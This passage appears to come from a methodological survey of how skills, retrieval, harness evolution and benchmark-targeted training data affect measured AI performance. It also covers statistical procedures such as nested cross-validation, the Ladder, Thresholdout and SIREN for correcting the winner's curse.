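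Jiang and colleagues also found that task success stayed stable when they placed similar, easily confused skills alongside the designated one. Other skills could provide useful guidance, and opening the designated skill did not guarantee success. This complicates both placebo and oracle tests, because a skill from the same library may be more relevant than it looks, and a task may have more than one right skill.

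### Runs in which the agent opened a skill

Many agents see a list of skills and decide for themselves whether to open one. Comparing the runs in which the agent opened a skill with the runs in which it didn't can make helpful skills look harmful, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and opens skills only on the easy ones. It solves 80% of the easy tasks with skills but would have solved 90% without them, and it solves 40% of the hard tasks. Runs with a skill succeed twice as often as runs without one, even though the skills lowered the agent's success rate. Zhang describes a study of 17 language models by Cho and Park in which a model may likewise do better on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't, yet do worse on the first group than it does with skills switched off.

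Zhang shows that the measured gain can still mislead if we take only the tasks on which the agent opened a skill and compare each run with a run of the same task with skills switched off. This comparison removes the difference between easy and hard tasks, but the agent's choice of when to open a skill can still distort the result. For example, suppose skills have no effect and every run has a 50% chance of success. If the agent opens a skill only in runs that are already going well, all of those runs succeed. Independent runs of the same tasks without skills succeed half the time, so the skills appear to add 50 percentage points. If the agent instead opened skills only after making a mistake, they would appear harmful.

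A fair estimate can't select runs by what happened during them. One way to avoid this is to run every task both with and without skills, and count every run whether or not the agent opened a skill. This gives the total effect, including any effect of just listing the skills in the prompt. Zhang cites a study that recorded failures in which the agent never opened a skill, but that study ran each condition only once per task and didn't test the list on its own.

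An evaluator can test whether opening a skill helps by saving the agent's state just before the decision, then continuing from there both with and without the skill. Both branches need the same remaining budget and must show the agent the same list of skills. A system called SkillApt uses a simpler version of this idea, learning from paired runs of the same task with and without a skill. It loaded a skill on only 31.5% of tasks but matched the 83.8% accuracy of a system that always loaded the top search result, so the other system's extra loads produced no net gain in accuracy.

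Counting the tasks that a skill "helped" or "harmed" can also mislead. Suppose two versions of an agent are identical and each solves every task half the time. With one run each, the first will succeed and the second will fail on about 25% of tasks. Running each version three times doesn't solve this, because the second will still have fewer successes than the first on about 34% of tasks. Comparing two sets of runs of the same version shows how many apparent losses to expect by chance.

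Knowledge that helps when given alone can also stop helping when it is one item among many. Zhang describes an experiment by Song and Wei on task-model pairs for which every provided skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Expanding the number of available skills to 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 points. Song and Wei attribute about 14 of those points to the agent choosing different skills and about 7 to the larger context, but the second figure is so uncertain that it could be zero. In the version Zhang read, Song and Wei don't say whether they used separate runs to choose the pairs and to measure the drop. If they used the same runs for both, the winner's curse would account for part of the drop.

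### The same computing budget

Some methods for improving an agent attempt every task several times before reporting a score, which would help an unmodified agent too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for harness evolution, in which a model repeatedly studies an agent's failures and rewrites the agent's instructions, tools, memory and control code.

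They tested every method on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, allowing five attempts per task. An agent with a fixed harness could make five independent attempts or keep revising one solution. Harness evolution revised one shared harness for all the tasks, and a variant revised a separate harness for each task. The table shows averages over three models. In the first column, the agent never saw test results and had to submit one answer. In the second, it saw whether each attempt passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

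| How the agent used its attempts | One submitted answer, no test results (%) | Any of five attempts, with test results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In the experiments with test results, most of the apparent gain from harness evolution came from extra attempts. The original harness solved 67.6% of tasks in a single attempt, and harness evolution solved 79.0%, about 11 points more. But the evolved harness solved 69.7% when it had only one attempt, and giving the original harness five attempts instead of one raised its score by 14 points.

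Even the remaining 2 points came from the tasks that had guided the rewriting. When the researchers evolved a harness on some tasks and tested it on 34 others, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the harness evolved. With so few test tasks, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

The equal budget covers only attempts. Harness evolution also uses computation to analyze failures and rewrite the harness, so matching total computation would probably have made its results look worse next to five independent attempts. Matching computation exactly is difficult, though. In the web-agent study by Hajimiri and colleagues, the plain agent with extra steps still used fewer tokens than the agents with added modules on most tasks, and slightly more on a few.

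Adding knowledge can also raise scores when the budget stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also keep notes in a memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

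These games gave the agent a lot to learn and frequent feedback, whereas a plain command line is already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The results also vary widely between games. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 on one of the 25 games, which accounts for about a fifth of its average gain. Limiting the number of actions also doesn't ensure that each version used the same number of tokens.

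Larger budgets can improve harness evolution itself, so comparisons between methods need equal budgets too. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models produced steadily better harnesses as their time limit rose from 24 to 48 hours. A method given 48 hours could therefore beat an equally good one given 24. But a larger budget does not guarantee a better result. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), which compares several methods, the one that used the most attempts did not come first. Together, that method and one other scored below the starting harness in half of their 24 combinations of harness and benchmark.

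### The same tuning effort

Equal computation during the test doesn't make a comparison fair if one side received more effort beforehand. Held-out items remove the inflation that comes from picking the highest score, but a real gain on them can still come from something other than the knowledge, such as a clearer statement of the answer format.

Those improvements can be large when the baseline is weak, like Hu and Tang's one-sentence instruction for sorting questions. Any new source of knowledge that came with a rewritten instruction would probably have looked like an improvement over it.

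In a fair test, the developer therefore gives the baseline as many tuning attempts as the knowledge, and tunes the placebo separately. Forty passages might work best when they are relevant, but forty irrelevant ones could overwhelm the model, and an unusually weak placebo makes the real content look better than it is. The developer then compares the best version of each of the three on held-out items.

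Taking the baseline's score from an earlier paper is riskier, because the training and tuning may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Fu and colleagues' results on TACRED, another test of relations between things in a sentence, show how misleading this can be. The published scores were 66.0 without knowledge and 68.0 for ERNIE, a gain of 2 points. When Fu and colleagues reran ERNIE with the matched facts, it averaged 63.8, more than 2 points below the published baseline. They suspect problems in the dataset, and scores also varied widely between seeds. But ERNIE scored 63.7 with random facts in the same setup, so matching the facts made almost no difference when the training and tuning were the same.

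## Do choices made on one benchmark carry over to others?

A configuration that really is better on one set of questions can be worse on another. Poulenard and colleagues' knowledge graph beat retrieved passages on questions about food but lost to them on Latin American culture as a whole. Held-out items and placebo controls can't reveal this problem if they come from the same benchmark as the items used for selection. Most developers choose a configuration on a benchmark and then use it on something at least slightly different, and some choices carry over much better than others.

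### Retrieval settings

A basic retrieval system has five main settings. The first two are the length of the passages and the overlap between neighboring ones, which lets a sentence cut off at the end of one passage appear whole in the next. The third is the embedding model, which turns text into vectors to find the passages most similar to the question. The last two are the language model that writes the answer and the number of passages it receives. A reranker is an optional sixth setting.

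Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tried three passage lengths, two overlaps, three embedding models, three numbers of passages and three answering models. That makes 162 configurations, even without rerankers or different instructions. The settings also interact, as *IRAH* (2026) notes. Ten passages of 512 tokens give the model twice as much to read as ten passages of 256, so the best number of passages may depend on their length.

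The researchers, who work at IBM, scored all 162 configurations on five datasets.

| Dataset | Documents | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIArxiv | Machine-learning papers | 41 | 30 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical texts | 1,000 | 150 |
| MiniWiki | Wikipedia | 663 | 150 |
| ClapNQ | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 150 |
| WatsonxQA | Product documentation | 45 | 30 |

The researchers then ran five search methods, each limited to trying 10 configurations. Each search selected the configuration that scored best on the development questions, which the researchers then scored on the test questions. Trying 10 configurations worked about as well as trying all 162, even when the search picked them at random. Test scores rose by as much as 20% between the first try and the tenth.

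Random search does well here partly because ten random picks include at least one of the best fifth of configurations about 90% of the time. Many configurations are also nearly as good as the best one. *AutoRAG-HP* (2024) describes the same pattern in an earlier tuning experiment, though Orbach and colleagues point out that it reported results on the same questions it used for tuning. Near-ties should make it less risky to reuse a configuration on a new dataset, since it can drop several places in the ranking and still lose little accuracy.

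On some datasets, the configuration that scored highest on the development questions scored much lower on the test questions than the best of the 162 configurations. Orbach and colleagues treat that best test score as the highest achievable performance. But it is the maximum of 162 scores on as few as 30 questions, and picking the maximum favors scores raised by luck, so it is inflated (the winner's curse). Some of the gap would probably appear even if the development winner were truly the best configuration.

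The choice of answering model carried over between datasets but not between scoring rules. When an AI judge scored the answers, the best configuration on all five datasets used Llama. When the score was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer, the best configuration always used Granite or Mistral. Unlike the judge's score, this share doesn't penalize a model for adding unnecessary material. Passage length and the number of passages may transfer less well. Orbach and colleagues cite RAGEval, a benchmark covering finance, law and medicine, where the best values of both depended strongly on the dataset.

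A good retrieval score doesn't guarantee good answers either. Answers improved quickly as retrieval went from poor to fair, but more slowly after that, because one or two relevant passages are enough for the model. Searches that chose the retrieval settings first took longer to find a good configuration than one that started with the answering model.

Developers often tune a small trial version of a system before connecting it to the full document collection. To test this approach, Orbach and colleagues reran some configuration searches with 100 development questions and fewer documents. On BioASQ, cutting the collection from about 40,000 documents to 10,000 made little difference. On ClapNQ, cutting it from about 178,000 to 1,000 led to worse configurations. Both trials used the same number of questions, so the much larger cut in documents may explain the difference. The right passage is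 much easier to find among 1,000 documents, so a weak retriever might do well in the trial but fail on the full collection.

### How many documents to retrieve

The best number of documents to retrieve depends on the task and the model. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-13B on three question-answering datasets and three programming datasets. For question answering, 5 to 10 documents worked best across models and datasets. For programming, the best number ranged from 1 to more than 16, depending on the model and dataset.

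Some of the variation in programming is probably chance. The programming datasets had only 100 or 200 tasks each, while the others had 2,000 questions each. With 200 tasks, chance can easily move two settings 2 points apart, which is enough to change which one scores highest when several are close. All three models are also old by now, so it is still worth running a search, and the range of 5 to 10 is a reasonable place to start.

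There is still good reason to expect the best number of documents to differ between models. Each extra document makes the model more likely to see the right one, but it also adds text that may distract it. A model that ignores irrelevant text well can therefore use more documents.

Whether retrieval helps also depends on what the model already knows. Zhao and colleagues varied recall, the share of the needed documents that the search finds. The recall at which retrieval started to help ranged from 0.2 to a perfect 1.0, depending on the model and dataset. On TriviaQA, which asks about common knowledge, retrieval helped only at near-perfect recall because the models could answer many of the questions without it. Even with perfect documents, the models failed on up to 12.6% of samples that they could solve without any. A developer who switches to a more knowledgeable model should therefore check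 whether retrieval still helps, because the old gain may have come from questions that the new model can answer alone.

### Skills on similar tasks

Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, tested whether a skill learned on one task helps with a closely related one. They used a benchmark of 360 tasks in which an agent looks up a figure on a live official website, such as the European Central Bank's exchange rate for a given day. They had GPT-5 turn each record of 50 solved tasks into a general procedure with placeholders for details such as the date and currency, checks on the answer, and advice for when a step fails.

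Each skill was tested on two other tasks that followed the same route through the website but asked for a different date, country or data series. An agent running on GPT-5 mini attempted each of these 100 tasks three times in each condition. It succeeded in 41.0% of attempts without a skill, 49.3% with the matching skill, and only 7.0% when given the raw record of the original successful attempt with the final answer removed.

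Agents given raw records usually gave up early, after 8 steps on average, compared with 20 for agents given no help. A raw record mixes the reusable route with pages and actions that fit only the old task. It also differs from a skill in length and layout, so the placeholders may not be the only cause of the 42-point difference.

The gain from matching skills is probably real. Across the 300 pairs of attempts, the skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, which gives a p-value of 0.003. That calculation treats three attempts at the same task as independent, so it overstates the evidence. If we count each task once, the skill raised the success rate on 27 tasks and lowered it on 12, and the p-value is about 0.02.

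In that experiment, the agent received the right skill. Quan and Liu then ran all 360 tasks once with different selections from the library. The table shows success rates in percent.

| What the agent received | Tasks with a matching skill (150) | Other tasks (210) | All tasks (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 44.0 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Five retrieved skills | 48.0 | 14.3 | 28.3 |
| Five random skills | 41.3 | 12.4 | 24.4 |
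| One optional skill | 46.0 | 11.4 | 25.8 |
| All 50 skills | 18.0 | 6.7 | 11.4 |

Retrieved skills made almost no difference overall because a small gain on tasks with a matching skill offset a small loss on the others. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If we take these differences at face value, retrieval helps only when more than about 37% of tasks have a matching skill, and 42% did on this benchmark. But the gain was only six tasks and the loss only five, so the true break-even point could be very different. The gain may also be smaller on new tasks, because the 150 matching tasks include the 50 from which the skills came.

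Telling the agent it could ignore a skill didn't prevent harm. On tasks without a matching skill, a single optional skill lowered success from 16.7% to 11.4% (p = 0.043). In some of these runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress. On the 100 new tasks with a match, the agent solved 45 with the optional skill and 45 without. This result and the earlier 8-point gain could both be right, because with one run per task, the difference has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

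In this study, skills transferred successfully to tasks similar to the original ones. The new tasks used the same website and route, and some still failed because of small differences in meaning, such as between a share's closing price and its adjusted closing price. An average gain on such tasks is weak evidence of how the same skills would perform on an unfamiliar website.

### Training data chosen to resemble a benchmark

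Developers can also keep training data because it raises a benchmark score. The best evidence on this comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when developers choose which web pages a model learns from. The same problem can arise when they add data to a finished model.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a data selection method that openly targets benchmarks. The researchers took examples from the benchmarks' training sets and ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to each example. A document scored well if it ranked high for any one example. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize high-scoring documents, applied it to the full collection and kept the top 10% of the text.

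They compared this with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favors text resembling popular explanations on Reddit and instructions with answers. The table shows average scores for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Selected to match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

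Selecting data to target the ten benchmarks gave the best score on those ten and the worst on the other 39. The same thing happened with a second collection of web text. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, because the ten benchmarks covered a fairly broad range of abilities but became a poor guide to general ability once the data selection targeted them.

However, the two rivals may have had an advantage on the 39 other benchmarks. One targeted those benchmarks directly, using all their available examples. The other came from the team that assembled the suite the 39 were drawn from, and that team had developed its filter by testing candidates on benchmarks. So the 2-point deficit may reflect the rivals' advantage as well as harm from targeting the ten.

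Targeting a single benchmark had much larger side effects. In shorter training runs, data selected to match HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gave 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Data selected to match MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU but only 50.8% on HellaSwag. Targeting all ten benchmarks together removed most of this trade-off, giving 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU.

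Leaked test questions don't explain the gains. Selecting data to match the benchmarks' test sets instead of their training sets changed the average score from 62.3 to 62.4, and removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered it by 0.2 points. The models had become better at these benchmarks and would also have scored higher on new questions of the same kind, so only different benchmarks could show where they did worse as a result.

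### Telling format from subject

Text that resembles a benchmark can teach a model how to take the test as well as the subject. A page of multiple-choice history questions contains some history, and it also shows that the expected answer is a single letter from a list.

During training, a model can become competent at one kind of question about facts before another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a model that could complete factual sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer open questions after 85,000, but needed 99,000 for multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice benchmark given at step 80,000 would have underestimated what the model knew.

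Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much such practice affects comparisons between models. They took 56 models that had not gone through instruction training and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones. Around that time, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting text as questions and answers, or choosing data by its effect on benchmarks. For the same training computation, the later models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

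The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 math problems before the GSM8K test. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between the groups became small and statistically insignificant. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

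This suggests that the newer models' main advantage was more practice. The GSM8K result doesn't show that the practice taught only format, though, because 600,000 math problems also teach a good deal of math. Extra practice probably didn't hide real differences by making all the models alike, since models trained with more computation still scored higher afterward.

A second experiment separates format from subject more cleanly by changing the format and keeping the questions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks one. In the "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished in the cloze version. On HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, they had no clear lead in the usual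 cloze version but gained a large one when the researchers converted the questions to multiple choice.

The newer models' advantage on MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions. A developer can test added training data the same way, by scoring the model before and after training on it, with and without lettered options. If the gain appears only with lettered options, the model probably learned the format. If it appears in both formats, the model probably learned something about the subject, although two formats can't rule out every shortcut.

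Checking training data for copied benchmark questions can find memorized items, but it can't show how much a model gained from practicing the same type of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check of this kind, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practicing the same type of task may matter more than leaked questions.

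Their results also raise doubt about what developers call high-quality data. DCLM-Baseline ranked first in a competition to select training data, and its filter used a popular set of instructions and answers as examples of good text. The dataset's advantage may come partly from containing more text that resembles the test tasks.

### When small trials predict large ones

Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers usually compare the datasets on small models and assume that the one that performs best will also do so at full size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models across 25 datasets, three random seeds and 14 model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters.

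Researchers compared 25 datasets two at a time and checked whether the better one for a small model was also better for the largest model. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time. About 60 of the 300 possible pairs therefore came out wrong, whereas guessing would get about 150 wrong.

That figure counts every pair equally, including pairs in which one dataset is obviously worse. A developer choosing the best dataset mostly needs to rank the top few correctly. These are likely to be the hardest to tell apart, although confusing two nearly equal datasets does little harm.

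Small trials predicted the results of the final training run much better on some benchmarks than on others. A small trial is informative when different datasets produce widely different scores and repeated runs on the same dataset produce similar ones. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, separated the datasets clearly and gave useful predictions even from very small models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless until the trial was nearly as large as the final training run. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores for some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across random seeds, so a one-point difference from a single run is weak evidence.

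The choice of score matters too. Small models fail nearly all programming tasks whatever data they were trained on, so their accuracy doesn't show which dataset is better. Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct solution, which can improve long before the model gets any task right. Using this score raised the share of correct choices between datasets from little better than guessing to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but it did not help on two math benchmarks.

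A small trial fails when one dataset is better for small models and another is better for large ones. A developer could try to predict such reversals by testing models of several sizes and extending the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation.

Some reversals are predictable. In the experiments on targeting benchmarks, larger models needed more variety, and the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% to 30% as the training computation grew a thousandfold. A developer who tuned the filter on a small model and then used it for a much larger one would throw away too much text. The 80% figure comes from a much smaller increase in size, from 150 million parameters to 1 billion, so it may be too optimistic for developers whose final model is hundreds of times larger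 than their trial models.

### When the benchmark is the intended use

Targeting a benchmark is not dishonest in itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who trained this way had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone do it. The researchers likewise propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This requires suitable practice data and extra computation, and it may not fully correct for a developer's large private collection of practice tasks.

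Choosing data by benchmark gains is even simpler to defend when a developer has one specific job in mind. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* starts from the idea that "everyday tasks come with a target", and presents training toward that target as the way to produce an expert model. A company that needs to extract totals from its own invoices has little reason to care if the model gets worse at trivia. If the benchmark is a random sample of those invoices, the company should choose the data that most improves the score.

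Even learning the format helps if the system will use the same format once deployed. A model that reliably writes totals in the layout the accounting software requires is more useful than one that gets the total right but writes it in a sentence. Practice with multiple-choice questions is of little use when customers type questions without answer options.

The defense covers only the use the benchmark represents. The company would still need held-out invoices to measure the gain, because choosing the right task doesn't prevent the winner's curse. It would also need new invoices if its suppliers changed their layouts, and it couldn't use the invoice score to claim that its model was better in general.

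A developer who does want a generally capable model can target many benchmarks and hold others out. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the researchers held out ten benchmarks, which they did not use to choose the model's data. Scores on these ten did not improve when the researchers went from targeting one benchmark to five, but rose steadily as they added more, up to 39. With all 39, the model slightly outscored DCLM-Baseline on the held-out benchmarks, by 65.0 to 64.8.

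## How can a score be protected or corrected after many comparisons?

Suppose the benchmark is a fair sample of the intended use, so the only remaining problem is that selection favors lucky scores. A developer can protect the score by limiting the information the search gets about the items used to compute it, or can estimate the effect of luck afterward and correct for it. Protection has to be in place before the search starts, while correction can sometimes work from stored results but needs more assumptions.

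### A held-out set opened once

The simplest protection is to split the benchmark at random before scoring anything. The developer chooses a configuration using one part, then freezes that configuration, the baseline and the scoring rule, and scores the configuration and the baseline once on the other part. Because the held-out items did not influence the choice, the measured gain is right on average, however many configurations the developer compared.

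Holding out questions leaves fewer for choosing. In the earlier example of 16 configurations whose true gains had a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing on all 400 questions gave a winner with an average true gain of 1.18 points. If the developer chooses on 200 questions and holds out the other 200, that average falls by about a fifth, to 0.95 points. The gain measured on the held-out questions is unbiased, but with only 200 of them its noise is about 2.2 points, far too much to distinguish 0.95 from zero.

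Held-out items also stop protecting the score if the developer revises the system after a disappointing result and tests it on the same items again. Keeping the best of four equally good versions would inflate the gain by about 1.6 points. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit avoided this problem because the search never used its result.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every item for both choosing and measuring, but never both in the same round. With 400 questions and five rounds, it works like this:

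1. Divide the questions at random into five groups of 80.
2. Set one group aside, run the whole selection on the other 320 questions, and score the winner on the 80.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups and average the five results.
4. Run the selection once more on all 400 questions to get the configuration to deploy.

In the example, this would give an estimated gain of about 1.11 points on average. The deployed winner's true gain averages 1.18 points, and its uncorrected gain averages 2.65. The estimate is slightly low because each round uses only 320 questions to choose a winner. It is still about as noisy as any other gain measured on 400 questions, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points.

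The five rounds may choose different configurations, so the average estimates how well the selection procedure's winners do in general. The winner from step 4 may do better or worse than this average.

Every choice has to be made inside the cross-validation rounds. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section on choosing input variables, explains that resampling can't measure the effect of selection done outside it. A developer who reads all 400 questions, writes an instruction, and then uses nested cross-validation only to choose a passage length will still get an inflated score.

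Cawley and Talbot (2010) show in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that some common ways of evaluating tuned models suffer from this kind of selection bias. They also argue that low noise in the selection score matters at least as much as being right on average. For example, choosing by a score that is 3 points too high for every configuration, give or take 1 point, will lead to better configurations than choosing by one that is right on average, give or take 4.

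For a fixed list of configurations, nested cross-validation requires no extra model calls, because the developer already has 6,400 stored results (16 configurations on 400 questions) and each round uses a different subset of them. But a search that writes new instructions in response to failures must start from scratch each round, so five rounds require about five times as many model calls as one.

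### The Ladder

Competition organizers, by contrast, must give competitors feedback for months on the same test items. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt propose revealing less. Their program stores each competitor's best published score. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the program publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 70%, a submission that scores 70.8% leaves the published score at 70%, while one that scores 71.6% raises it to 72%.

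This defeats the voting trick described earlier, which requires the analyst to know which of the 1,000 sets of random answers scored above 50%. With a 1-point step, the published score would change only once or twice over the 1,000 submissions, so the analyst would have almost nothing to combine.

Limiting the information in the feedback protects the score. With a 1-point step, the published score can rise at most 100 times, and the feedback reveals only when it rose and to what value, so even thousands of unsuccessful attempts add very little information.

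Blum and Hardt prove that if the test items are independent draws from one source, the Ladder's published score probably stays close to the true performance of the competitor's best submission so far, even if the competitor adapts to the feedback. The error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 14 points for 400 items, and reducing it to 1 point takes a million items. These are worst-case bounds, and the Ladder also gave useful rankings when Blum and Hardt tried it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

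The guarantee weakens if one competitor opens several accounts, because each account has its own best score and receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

A developer could also put the Ladder between a search program and its selection set. However, the step would have to be about as large as the noise, so the search would miss smaller gains, much as the strict acceptance rules did in Hu and Tang's experiments. The Ladder restricts only the score, so it offers no protection if the model that rewrites the instructions can read the failed questions.

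### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed another program for answering repeated questions about a held-out set. They describe it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) under the name Thresholdout. The analyst can see everything in a training set but can use the held-out set only through the program. To check the accuracy of a configuration, Thresholdout does the following:

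1. It measures accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy. It adds a little random noise to this comparison.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy plus some random noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If an instruction scores 71% on the training set and 70% on the held-out set, the program will usually return 71%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 80% and 70%, the program returns something like 70.6% and uses up one unit of the budget. According to KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015), the method reveals nothing about the held-out data unless the analyst has overfitted to the training set, and the noise then prevents overfitting to the held-out set.

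The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any single item. With budget *B*, noise level σ and *n* held-out items, replacing one item can change the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most e^(2*B*/σ*n*). If this factor is close to 1, the analyst can't learn enough about particular items to exploit them.

With a budget of 10, noise of about 1 point (σ = 0.01) and 10,000 items, the factor is e^0.2, or 1.22. With 400 items it is e^5, or about 150, which gives practically no protection. Reducing the factor to 1.22 with 400 items would require noise of about 25 points, which would make the answers useless.

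With enough items, the reusable holdout allows many more questions than ordinary reuse. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a data set of *n* items can support a number of questions exponential in *n* if the analyst fixes them all in advance. If the analyst adapts them to earlier answers, the number is only proportional to *n* without protection and about *n*² with the reusable holdout. Oded Goldreich, commenting on *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis* by the same team, notes that earlier work had shown it is hard to go beyond that.

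The Ladder and Thresholdout therefore suit organizers with very large test sets better than developers with a few hundred questions.

### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure, SIREN, for reporting a score after a search over instructions or worked examples. It begins once the search is over:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search kept.
2. Score every candidate on a pool of fresh items that the search never used.
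3. Split the pool at random into a choosing half and a scoring half. Give each candidate a weight based on its score on the choosing half, then use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the scoring half.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new pool by randomly reweighting the items, here 2,000 times.

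An item can affect the result through its score and by shifting the weights, and the bootstrap accounts for both. The bootstrap takes milliseconds because it reuses the stored scores. Most of the work is in scoring the fresh pool, since ten candidates and 1,251 items require about 12,500 scored answers.

The result estimates how well someone would do on new items by applying this weighting rule to this shortlist. It isn't the score of any single winner, because different splits can favor different candidates. The estimate is closer to what readers want to know if they plan to use the method on their own data. But SIREN covers only the last stage of tuning, so its uncertainty estimate leaves out the chance that a new search would produce a different shortlist.

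SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single top candidate because, when two candidates are nearly tied, a few different items can change the winner, and the bootstrap formula doesn't account for that jump. In simulations with near-ties, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time in the worst case when a single candidate was picked. With weights, they did so between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

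An ordinary error bar around the winner's score is unreliable after many comparisons. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, a conventional 95% interval contained the winner's true score only 49.3% of the time, because it was centered on an inflated score. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and one with three. The system with 50 had the higher best score in 94% of trials.

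### SIREN on MMLU-Pro

The main experiments used the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For each subject, Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 open-weight models with random search and with MIPROv2, each at four computing budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The searches used 100 questions per subject, and the fresh pools had 1,251 math and 1,101 law questions.

They compared four ways of reporting the tuned score. The table shows each method's average error and in how many cases it correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default. "SIREN's target" is the expected result of SIREN's weighting rule. A method's "own target" is the expected result of that method's own selection rule.

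| Reporting method | Error, SIREN's target (points) | Error, own target (points) | Correct verdicts, SIREN's target | Correct verdicts, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 | 109 | 165 |
| Choose on one part, score on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 | 121 | 126 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 | 135 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 167 | 165 |

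Most of the 1.85-point error in reporting the top score, measured against SIREN's target, is probably not due to luck. SIREN's weights are proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1. A candidate that scores 10 points higher than another therefore gets only e^0.1, or about 1.11, times the other's weight. So SIREN's target was close to a plain average of the shortlist, including its worst members.

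For Qwen2.5-7B on math with random search and the smallest budget, the top candidate scored 32.4% and SIREN reported 21.3%. Choosing the top candidate on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3% on average, so luck explains almost none of the 11-point gap. A developer who deployed the top candidate could expect about 32%, while SIREN's 21.3% is the expected score for a developer who picks from the shortlist almost at random.

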